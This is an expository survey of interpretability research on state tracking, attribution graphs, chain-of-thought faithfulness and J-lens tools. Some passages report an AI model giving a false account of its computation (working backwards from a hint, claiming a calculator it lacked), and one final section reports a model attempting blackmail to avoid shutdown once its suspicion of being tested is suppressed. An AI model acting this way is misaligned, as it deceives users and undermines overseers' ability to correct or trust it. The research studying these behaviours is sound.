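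In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the question is about Carla and the cup. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the answer takes shape in these layers:

| Layers | Token | What its activation contains |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Each character and container | Whether it came first or second |
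| 33–38 | Each drink | The markers of its character and container, and its own marker |
| 34–52 | The last token | The marker of the right drink, here "second" |
| From 56 | The last token | The drink itself, "coffee" |

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues used a second story in which Carla comes first and pours tea. They copied the last token's activation from that story into the original one. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from coffee to tea. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, the first drink in the original story. This surprising answer is the evidence for the third row. All the tests used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly.

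They also explain why a model would store addresses before any question arrives. When it reaches the word "coffee", the model can't work out every possible answer in advance, but it can label each fact so that a later token can find it.

### The tag on a removed object

Removing an object is harder to study than adding one, because a correct answer does not mention the removed object. Tang and colleagues compared the scores CodeLlama-13B gave to objects in the same puzzle with and without a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". Adding the sentence raised most objects' scores. The removed object's score rose least, so it fell relative to the others. It also fell relative to the others, though by less, when the question was about a different box.

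The researchers suspected that the model attaches a "remove tag" to the object. To find the tag, they trained probes to tell whether an object was in a box, had left it or had never been there. The probes worked at two places in the sentence, the word "jar" and the number "2", most clearly around layers 5 to 10.

Then they erased what the probes read, one layer at a time, in 100 puzzles that the model had answered correctly. If the model uses the tag, erasing it should return the jar to the answer, and the clock should stay. This happened when they erased the tag at "jar" in the early layers. Erasing it at "2" did not have this effect, even over many layers at once, and neither did pushing the activation towards "still in the box". So although the probe could read at "2" that the jar had left the box, the model did not use that information to leave the jar out of its answer.

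The model processes "jar" before "from Box 2", so the tag at "jar" must be the same whichever box the sentence names. A later step could still combine the tag with the box number, but the failed erasures at "2" suggest that this hardly happens. Tang and colleagues conclude that the tag suppresses the object everywhere.

### Predicting failures from the tag

The original puzzles contain only one of each object, so suppressing a removed object everywhere gives the same answer as taking it out of the right box. A person who read thousands of these puzzles and the model's correct answers would have no reason to suspect that the model was suppressing the object everywhere. Tang and colleagues used the tag to work out where the two methods would give different answers.

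In one new puzzle, the hat is in Box 3. The instruction is "Remove the hat from Box 0", and the question is what Box 3 contains. The correct answer is still "hat", because the hat was never in Box 0. If the tag works as Tang and colleagues think, the model marks the word "hat" as removed before it reads the box number. The retrieval heads should still lead to the hat, but the tag lowers its score, so the model may name something else or leave the hat out.

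In another kind of puzzle, Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, the one in Box 0 is removed, and the question is about Box 3. In the last kind, the peach is moved from Box 1 to Box 0, and the question is about Box 0. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 puzzles of each kind. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object, and how many of these failures they could fix by erasing the tag in the single best layer.

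| Puzzle | CodeLlama-13B failed | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B failed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two objects with the same name | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Removed object put back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The 13B model fails as predicted. Erasing the tag brings the object back, which is good evidence that the tag causes most of the failures in the first two rows. Erasing it helps less when an object is put back, possibly because the model must also get two events in the right order.

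The tag explains the larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, less well. A tag that suppressed an object everywhere should make the model lose the object even after someone put it back, but this almost never happened. The 50% repair rate in that row is based on four failures at most. The model must have some way to overrule the tag or to take account of order, but Tang and colleagues did not find it. They also tried and failed to trace a full circuit for removal. They think a mechanism specific to each box exists alongside the tag but is usually too weak to override it.

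The first row is also debatable, because someone who hears "Remove the hat from Box 0" when the hat is in Box 3 might assume the speaker got the number wrong and take the hat out anyway. Nobody could reasonably read the other two kinds of puzzle that way.

Erasing the tag is useful for testing the explanation, but it would not be a practical fix, because the same edit makes the model treat the jar as still there in an ordinary puzzle where it really has gone. The existing puzzles had missed the problem because both methods were consistent with their text and correct answers. The activations showed which new sentences would distinguish the two methods, though a careful tester might have thought of using two pills without looking inside the model.

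### Models that combine changes across layers

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied models that combine changes inside the network. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The input describes each rearrangement by the places to rearrange and never names an object.

Many of the models learned something close to what the researchers call the associative algorithm. Let $a_t$ be the rearrangement at position $t$, and let a product mean carrying out one rearrangement after another. In the ideal version, the activation at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ represents

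$$h_{t,\ell} = a_{t-2^\ell+1} \cdots a_t,$$

which is the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ rearrangements. Each layer doubles the number, so seven layers are enough for 100.

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and there are four instructions: swap the first two places, swap the last two, swap the first two again, and swap the first and third. A person would go through BAC, BCA and CBA and return to ABC. The algorithm first combines the instructions in pairs. The first pair moves the front object to the end, and the second pair moves the end object to the front. In the next layer, the algorithm combines these two results, which cancel out. The last position gets the right answer without using CBA, the order after the third instruction.

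Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then found the rest in a similar way. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. Models with the plain associative method usually handled longer sequences better. Li, Guo and Andreas found no model that went through the instructions one at a time. They caution that their tests can rule out an algorithm but can't prove that a model uses it.

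These results don't contradict those of Tang and colleagues, because the tasks differ. "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" names the apple, so a model can find its new box from that sentence alone. "Swap the first two places" doesn't mention the apple, so a model can find its new place only if it has already computed where the apple was. Tang and colleagues give this as the likely reason the results differ. The training also differs, since Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models on the task they examined. They leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

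The evidence for H4 has a gap. Probing for a box's earlier contents at the last token would miss the associative algorithm, which never produces them there. The probes at the box numbers in each sentence are better evidence against the algorithm, because it should leave an up-to-date result at every change.

### Small models and natural stories

On the boxes task, success seemed to require large models with a lot of training on code. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, report good results from much smaller models on short stories. In one story, Emma puts a wallet into a bag, moves it to a box and glances out of the window. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to two continuations, in which Emma later picks up the wallet from either the box or the bag. Choosing at random would be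 correct 50% of the time.

The Pythia models' accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion. The version with 410 million parameters was about as good as people, who chose the right location 79.3% of the time in a similar test. When people wrote the location themselves, they were right 87.2% of the time for the simplest stories and 65.0% of the time for stories with three objects. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters, were almost always right. Replacing the objects with made-up words or absurd ones, such as a volcano in a drawer, changed the models' accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points, so they were not just guessing based on where objects usually go.

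The comparison is a little unfair to the human participants, who had 40 seconds to read a story and then answered a question about it, apparently from memory. A model can attend to every word of the story while it answers.

The stories are also easier than the boxes for reasons unrelated to natural language. They ask where one object is, not what a box contains. In all the stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the right answer is the last place named for the object in the latest sentence that mentions it. A model could answer correctly by looking up that sentence, which is close to what Tang and colleagues found in the boxes task. No object leaves the scene permanently and no two objects share a name, so a tag that suppressed removed objects everywhere would cause no errors. A model can therefore do better than people on the stories and still lose track of the second pill.

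### How far these results reach

Most of the detailed evidence about changes comes from CodeLlama-13B. In puzzles where someone adds an object to a box, the model's first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but it listed the box's full contents correctly only 19% of the time. The circuit therefore explains how the model finds one object but not how it produces a complete answer.

Results also depend on the prompt. In puzzles with one change to the queried box, Llama-3.1-70B listed the right contents 28.8% of the time when given only the puzzle and 91.3% of the time when also given instructions and two solved examples. Tang and colleagues studied its activations mainly with only the puzzle. They also compared the scores of removed objects with and without solved examples in models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, and most of the models showed some suppression across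 boxes in both cases. However, solved examples seemed to change how the suppression worked in CodeLlama-13B but not in Gemma-2-9B, so an explanation based on one prompt may not hold for another.

Researchers can study current models only through their outputs. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 on long lists of changes to variables. All four did well when each change simply gave a variable a new value. The boxes task is mostly of this kind, because each sentence states where an object goes. When changes added to an old value or swapped two variables, accuracy fell to chance at lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Smaller open models also did much better with some wordings of the same changes than with others. These results show where the newest models fail, but not whether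 they use anything like a remove tag.

Tang and colleagues suggest that models follow changes better when they write out their reasoning because each written step shortens the text over which a tag has to last. Their measurements make this doubtful for removals. The tag at the box number fades over a long text, but the model doesn't seem to use it, and the tag at the object stays about equally strong throughout. A simpler possibility is that a written line such as "Box 3: jar, pill" gives the model a new sentence to look up that doesn't mention a removal.

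## Tracing the computation behind written reasoning

The circuits for the boxes task explain answers that a model gives without writing steps. When a model writes steps, or describes its method afterwards, researchers can trace its computation and check whether the text matches. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic.

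### Sparse features

Describing a computation in words requires parts of the model that a person can name. Neurons are mostly unsuitable, since a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the companion paper on methods, instead uses a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's feedforward networks with a much larger set of units. The training penalises the transcoder for using many of these units, the sparse features, at once, so only a few are active on any token.

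Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream that the feedforward network in layer $\ell$ reads, and $y^\ell$ that network's output. The transcoder computes the feature activations $a^\ell$ and an imitation $\hat{y}^\ell$ of the output:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k.$$

JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Because of the sum, a feature in layer $k$ can contribute to the output of layer $k$ and every later layer. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and $y^\ell$, plus the penalty on active features.

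The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely, but the name can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues concluded from sample texts that one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", when it meant "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". They could catch such mistakes in arithmetic by running every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but most concepts can't be tested on every possible case.

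### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features led to one output token on one prompt. Making and checking one takes seven steps:

1. Replace the feedforward networks with the transcoder. The result is the replacement model, in which attention works as before.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Add an error term wherever the imitation differs from the real output, and freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at their values from this run. For this prompt, the replacement model now gives exactly the original's output.
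3. Make a node for each prompt token, active feature, error term and likely next token.
4. Draw edges between the nodes to show how much each one contributes to later ones.
5. Prune the graph by keeping only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
6. Group features with related meanings by hand, and label the groups.
7. Change a group of features in the original model, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

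The edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection, either within one token position or through the frozen attention. As an invented example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 contributes 3. If the other edges into $t$ add up to −1, then $t$ receives 2 in total and is active if its threshold is lower than that.

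Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, a program estimates each node's influence by adding up all the paths from that node to the output, so features that act only through other features also count. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth.

The last step is essential because the earlier steps describe the replacement model. The researchers usually set a group of features to the negative of its original activation, which pushes the original model away from the concept those features represent.

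### What the graphs leave out

Without the error terms, the replacement model is a rough copy. In a test that left out the easiest prompts, the replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The largest transcoder for Haiku fails to reproduce about 22% of the feedforward networks' output, by a normalised measure of error. In a graph, this missing part appears as error nodes, which influence the output but are unexplained. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were ones that worked.

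Freezing attention causes a different gap, because a graph then shows what information moved between tokens but not why attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributes the answer "B" to a feature at option B, but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct. The boxes task would probably have the same problem, since its important step is using attention to find the right object.

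Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Haiku, because its weights are not public. But Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring features, reports that several groups have re-implemented the method, with tools for small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku's graph has two main paths that run side by side. A person who learned addition at school instead works in sequence, adding 6 and 9, writing 5, carrying 1, and adding it to 3 and 5.

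| Path | Features for the two numbers | Combined feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | "Ends in 6" and "ends in 9" | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | The sum ends in 5 |
| Approximate size | "Near 36" and "near 60" | "Near 36 plus near 60" | The sum is near 92 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do, and uses a rough estimate to get the rest.

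To check this, the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6". The last-digit path collapsed, but the estimate near 92 remained mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, as the graph predicts. The 8 looks like the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By that logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. These results are good evidence for two separate paths, but they don't account for every digit.

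Lindsey and colleagues then had Haiku answer the same question in a chat and asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for the sum it gave in the chat contained the same features as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through weight changes that improved its predictions.

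The explanation is partly accurate, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get the final 5. The carrying is a false cause of the kind described earlier, and it could mislead someone trying to predict the model's errors. Forgetting to carry would give 85, which is 10 too low. A bad estimate could just as well make the answer 10 too high, and it could cause errors even in sums that need no carrying.

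The same feature also helps with addition in texts that do not look like arithmetic. Haiku used it to complete the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

### Working backwards from a hint

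The other comparison uses steps that Haiku writes before its answer. In one problem, Haiku must multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It can't compute that cosine, at least not directly. The user adds that they worked it out by hand and got 4.

Haiku writes that the cosine is 0.8, though it is about 0.755, and that multiplying by 5 gives 4. In the graph, the 0.8 comes from the 4 in the hint and the 5 in the upcoming multiplication. The model divided 4 by 5 to find a value that would lead to the suggested answer, then presented that value as the result of a calculation.

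Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the output away from 0.8. Changing the number in the hint led Haiku to write steps that ended at the new number. A behavioural hint test could also have found this dependence on the hint, but it would not have shown that the model calculated 0.8 by division.

Without a hint, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the model seems to have guessed. But Lindsey and colleagues caution that it might have used something the graph missed, such as the fact that cosines of large arbitrary numbers are often close to 1 or −1.

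In the last case, the written steps matched the computation. The problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that Haiku got its answer from the square root of 64. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the model sometimes wavered in its text but always ended with the correct answer. Haiku can therefore write both true and invented accounts of its calculations in much the same style.

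These prompts are few and artificial, and the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find. They also couldn't explain why the model used the hint at all, because that depends on attention.

### Testing the circuit

An attribution graph is itself a simplified account that people find convincing. It could be plausible without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg define those terms, so its faithfulness needs to be tested separately.

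The transcoder is trained to match the feedforward networks' outputs, not the way they produce them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model completing the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another over many layers, but the cross-layer transcoder reduces this chain to a short path. If the model really uses the long chain, the shorter graph predicts the right answer but misdescribes how the model reaches it. The penalty on active features could encourage this error, because a short path needs fewer of them.

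Their broader tests gave mixed results. The influence a graph assigned to one feature over another correlated fairly well (0.72) with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change in the original model and in the prompt-specific replacement, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The checks in the case studies are also rather easy to pass, because they change whole groups of features, hold attention fixed, and often use the range of layers where the effect is largest.

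A circuit still has an advantage over a model's description of itself, because it predicts what will happen when someone changes a specific part of the model, and an experiment can prove that prediction wrong. The claim that Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of a sum passed this kind of test. The claim that Haiku adds without carrying is weaker, because it relies on the absence of a carrying step in a graph that leaves out much of the computation.

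### Patching activations across reasoning steps

Tracing a single token by hand takes a lot of work, and reasoning text may run to hundreds of tokens. Several 2026 studies use more automatic methods, on open models much weaker than today's best.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, looked for attention heads that carry information from the written steps to the answer. They gave 32 simple word problems to Qwen2.5-0.5B twice, once with a worked example that included reasoning and once with an example that had only an answer. Both prompts led the model to write "The answer is" before its result.

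For every token of the reasoning, they took the output of one attention head and inserted it into the direct run, just after "The answer is". They repeated this for each head and, to reduce noise, grouped the results by the token's part of speech, such as noun, verb or number. No single head made a meaningful difference, so they chose the three most effective heads for each part of speech and inserted all their outputs together.

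One of their measures uses the lead $M$ of the correct answer's logit over the best alternative:

$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{direct}}}{M_{\text{reasoning}} - M_{\text{direct}}}.$$

If the lead is −1 in the direct run, 3 in the run with reasoning and 1 after patching, the patch has recovered half the difference. Patching all the chosen heads moved the direct run substantially towards the run with reasoning. Patching in activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce the effect.

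Dura and colleagues then set the chosen heads' outputs to zero while the model wrote its reasoning. The table shows how many of the 32 problems the model still solved.

| Heads set to zero | With reasoning | Direct answer | Bare sum, such as 14 + 312 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Chosen by patching | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Chosen by their response to random activations | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Chosen at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

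The second and third rows use one of two selection measures, and the other gives somewhat different numbers. The chosen heads clearly matter for solving problems with reasoning, but they also matter for bare sums, and removing them made the model mix up the example with the question and lose track of where to put its answer. The result is consistent with the written steps being useful, but it is little evidence of whether they are true. In the cosine problem, too, activations from the written 0.8 would presumably help produce the final 4.

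### Shared features and mismatched graphs

Another approach is to test whether a model relies on the same features with and without written reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families (1.7 to 9 billion parameters) and four sets of maths, logic and science questions. It used a sparse autoencoder, which is similar to a transcoder but reconstructs the activation it reads instead of predicting a network's output.

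They ran each question both ways, kept the cases where the two answers agreed, and found the set $S$ of features that were active at the answer position in both runs. They then removed those features from the activation $r$ in the direct run:

$$r' = r - \sum_{i \in S} a_i\, d_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. The drop in the answer's probability is their measure of faithfulness.

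The two runs shared many features, and removing these usually lowered the probability far more than removing other features at random. However, the amount of overlap hardly predicted the size of the drop. When the overlap was above its median, the drop was above its median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Similar activations are therefore poor evidence that a model relies on the features they share.

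Even a large drop shows only that both ways of answering depend on the same features. The measure doesn't compare those features with the content of the written reasoning, so it is weaker evidence about the text than the word "faithfulness" suggests. Wang and colleagues made that comparison in a few examples. When answering a question about Chinese folk art, Gemma-2-9B wrote about the art form's survival, and some of the shared features matched this. Another shared feature responded to exam-style text and translations from Chinese. Across their examples, some features that mattered for the answer didn't correspond to anything in the text, and parts of the text matched none of the most active features.

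*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that uses circuits to detect unfaithful reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B. For each sentence of reasoning, the program picks a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It traces a small attribution graph from these tokens, and a neural network compresses the graph into a vector. The program compares the vectors for all the sentences, and the links between them, with a second set that represents the written text. If the two differ too much, it labels the reasoning unfaithful.

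On four sets of questions, the detector agreed with human labels 69% to 78% of the time, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged the text alone. The circuits seem to help, but the labels, like those that Angdembay and colleagues used, come from people reading the text. The second set of vectors is also an average of the model's own activations in layer 15. The detector therefore compares two measurements of the network and learns which differences go with a human label of "unfaithful".

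### Training the text and the computation to agree

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compares specific statements in the text with specific internal evidence, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three tasks.

One task uses questions such as "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?" A model can first find the spouse, Justin Bieber, and then his mother. The researchers check whether his name appears in the written reasoning, and whether a probe detects him in the activations at the end of "Hailey Bieber", either in the question or in the first reasoning step. In the hint task, they compare whether the model acknowledges a hint in its text with whether a probe detects the hint's influence.

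The third task is to multiply two-digit numbers by writing two partial products and adding them. For 23 × 45, these would be 115 and 920, which add up to 1,035. To test whether the model really adds them, the researchers change one, say from 115 to 118, and see if the total becomes 1,038. They train a probe to predict the result from the activation just before the total. The text counts as showing the method if the partial products in it add up to the written total.

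Each example thus gets two yes-or-no answers, one from the text and one from the probe. Let $n_{\text{yes}}$ and $n_{\text{no}}$ be the shares where both say yes or both say no, and $m$ the share where they disagree. The score, CoT-Interpretability Alignment, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2n_{\text{yes}}}{2n_{\text{yes}} + m} + \frac{2n_{\text{no}}}{2n_{\text{no}} + m}\right).$$

For Qwen3 on the two-step questions, both answers were yes in 11.1% of cases and no in 45.9%, and they differed in 43.0%. The two fractions are 0.34 and 0.68, which gives a score of 0.51. A perfect match would score 1, but even a completely truthful model would probably score below that because the probes were only 83% to 91% accurate.

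The researchers then trained the models to make the text and the probe agree. In the simplest method, a model writes several solutions to each problem and trains on those where the text matches the probe, whether or not the answer is right. The other two methods are DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse solutions, and GRPO, the reinforcement learning method Gao and colleagues adapted for their world models. Both score a solution by whether its answer is correct and whether its text matches the probe. The table shows the score before training and after the best of the three methods.

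| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.467 → 0.587 | 0.511 → 0.712 | 0.448 → 0.689 |
| Hints | 0.595 → 0.689 | 0.586 → 0.707 | 0.574 → 0.729 |
| Multiplication | 0.587 → 0.692 | 0.590 → 0.678 | 0.759 → 0.870 |

A model's written reasoning can come to match its computation because the writing becomes more accurate, or because the model starts to compute what it writes. To find out which had happened, Hong and colleagues intervened on the examples that had moved towards a match, using the model from before training and the model from after it.

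| Task | Intervention | Output changed, before | Output changed, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | Replace the activation for the person in the middle | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Hints | Remove the hint | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Multiplication | Replace the partial products with wrong ones | 29.0% | 72.0% |

Training changed how the models multiplied. Before training, they often wrote sensible partial products but produced the total some other way. Afterwards, they used the partial products much more and multiplied more accurately. On the other two tasks, the influence of the activation or the hint stayed about the same, so training mostly changed what the models reported. The pattern was similar but weaker over the whole test set.

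The multiplication result is convincing because it comes from changing the written numbers and observing the effect on the total. However, Llama often used the partial products but added them incorrectly, and the score counts this arithmetic mistake as a mismatch even though the text may accurately describe how the model made it.

The two-step questions are harder to interpret. The most common mismatch, in 32% to 54% of cases, was that the text named a person whom the probe did not find. The researchers infer that the model took a shortcut to the answer and did not use the intermediate person, despite what it wrote. But the model must have computed the name by the time it wrote it, so the probe may have looked at too early a token. Once the name is in the text, later steps can also read it from there. Replacing the activation also changed the output in 61% of the examples, which would be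 odd if the activation held nothing relevant.

The largest change in Qwen3 after training was that it stopped making such statements in 21% of cases. This counts as an improvement in the score because the text now matches the probe's negative result. If the probe was right, the reasoning has lost a false claim, but if it failed to detect the name, training has taught the model to leave out a step it used.

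A model trained on a probe's output might learn to score well on the probe without becoming more truthful. Hong and colleagues therefore scored the models again with a different tool for each task, such as the pattern of attention for multiplication, and the scores still rose. In Qwen3 and Gemma, training on two-step questions also raised the score on hints by 0.09 to 0.17, and training on hints raised the score on two-step questions by about 0.1. Training on multiplication hardly raised either score, as one would expect if the first two tasks taught a habit of reporting and multiplication taught a way of calculating.

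## Tools that describe internal states in words

A probe can detect only what its training examples were labeled for, and an attribution graph takes a lot of manual work. Several tools translate activations directly into words, which makes inspecting a model's internal states much faster. But their output is also text, and it can convince a reader even when it is false.

### The logit lens

The simplest of these tools, the logit lens, needs no training. It decodes an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used it to decode the vectors of models with a latent chain of thought. In the boxes puzzle, a researcher could apply it to the final "the" after each layer and see at which layer "peach" first ranks near the top of the predictions.

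The logit lens works best in late layers. An early layer may represent "peach" with a different direction from the one the unembedding matrix maps to that token, and the lens then lists unrelated tokens because later layers have not yet converted it. The tuned lens corrects for this with an extra matrix for each layer, which researchers train to match the model's final output. But if activations about spiders' legs usually lead to the answer "8", the tuned lens can learn to show "8" at a layer where the model has only computed "spider".

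### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model says. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. Each entry gives how much one number in the final layer's vector moves when one number in the earlier vector moves slightly. For each layer $\ell$, the J-lens averages these tables:

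$$J_\ell = \underset{t \,\le\, s}{\text{mean}} \;\; \frac{\partial y_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $y_s$ is the final layer's vector at position $s$, which is either $t$ or a later position. The mean covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, the lens computes

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

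where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual normalisation. Without $J_\ell$, this would be the logit lens.

In an invented example, the activation is $h = (1, 2)$, and the unembedding matrix takes the logit for "peach" from the first number and the logit for "clock" from the second. The logit lens ranks "clock" first. If the later layers swap the two numbers, then $J_\ell h = (2, 1)$ and the J-lens ranks "peach" first.

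The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one prompt. An activation for "peach" might make the model more likely to say "Box 1" in one text and "sweet" in another. Over many texts, the word it promotes most consistently should be "peach".

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens lists from its middle layers included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 read (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of its lists at successively later layers. The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

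### A small shared workspace

Each vocabulary token has its own J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these vectors can add up to almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the set of activations that can be made by adding a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The part of activations that lies in the J-space accounts for less than 10% of their variation.

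They claim that it nevertheless works like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain. In that theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a shared space that all of them can read. In Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding layers run from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network.

The main evidence comes from swapping one concept for another. Let the columns of $V$ be the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The researchers calculate $c = V^{+} h$, the amount of each in the activation ($V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), and write

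$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. If the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it ends up with 0.5 and 3, and everything else stays the same. After this swap, the answer to the question about legs changed from 8 to 6.

| What the researchers swapped | Prompts | New answer came out on top |
|---|---|---|
| The unspoken middle step, using J-lens vectors | 50 two-step questions | 70% (Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5), 54% (Haiku 4.5) |
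| One concept in several kinds of question, such as France's capital, language and continent | 192 | 40%, or 53% at double strength |
| The J-space part of a vector found without the lens | 90 two-step questions | 61% |
| The rest of that vector | The same 90 | 28% |

The last two rows show tests of whether the J-space is special. For each middle step, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over prompts that imply it, to get a vector that doesn't depend on the lens. The J-space part made up only about 10–15% of the vector's variance but produced most of the effect. When they swapped the rest and also held the concept's J-space amounts at their original values, the swap worked only 6% of the time.

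Swapping the middle step ("spider") took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer ("8"). If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The difference is good evidence that the model computes "spider" first and then uses it. Many swaps failed, so the J-lens vectors only approximate what the model uses. Swaps worked worst for number words, which were only weakly present in the J-space.

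A word can appear on the list without affecting the model's output. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read Spanish passages while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was on the lists about equally often in both tasks, but the swap changed only the answer about the author.

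The list can also omit something that the model uses. Sonnet continued a text with fixed-width lines and broke the lines in the right places, so it must have kept track of the number of characters. But no numbers appeared on the lists until the researchers asked about the line's length.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were barely affected. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps. Written steps may therefore hold results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space, which is one way reasoning text can affect the answer.

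The researchers also tried the lens on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. As Sonnet read the emails, the lens's word lists included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the vectors for "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and similar words, the share of runs in which Sonnet wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Suspicion of a test probably restrained the model. But removing the vector for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and what it writes affects what it does next. The results therefore don't separate the effect of a silent suspicion from the effect of one the model would have written in its reasoning.

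### Reviews of the workspace claim

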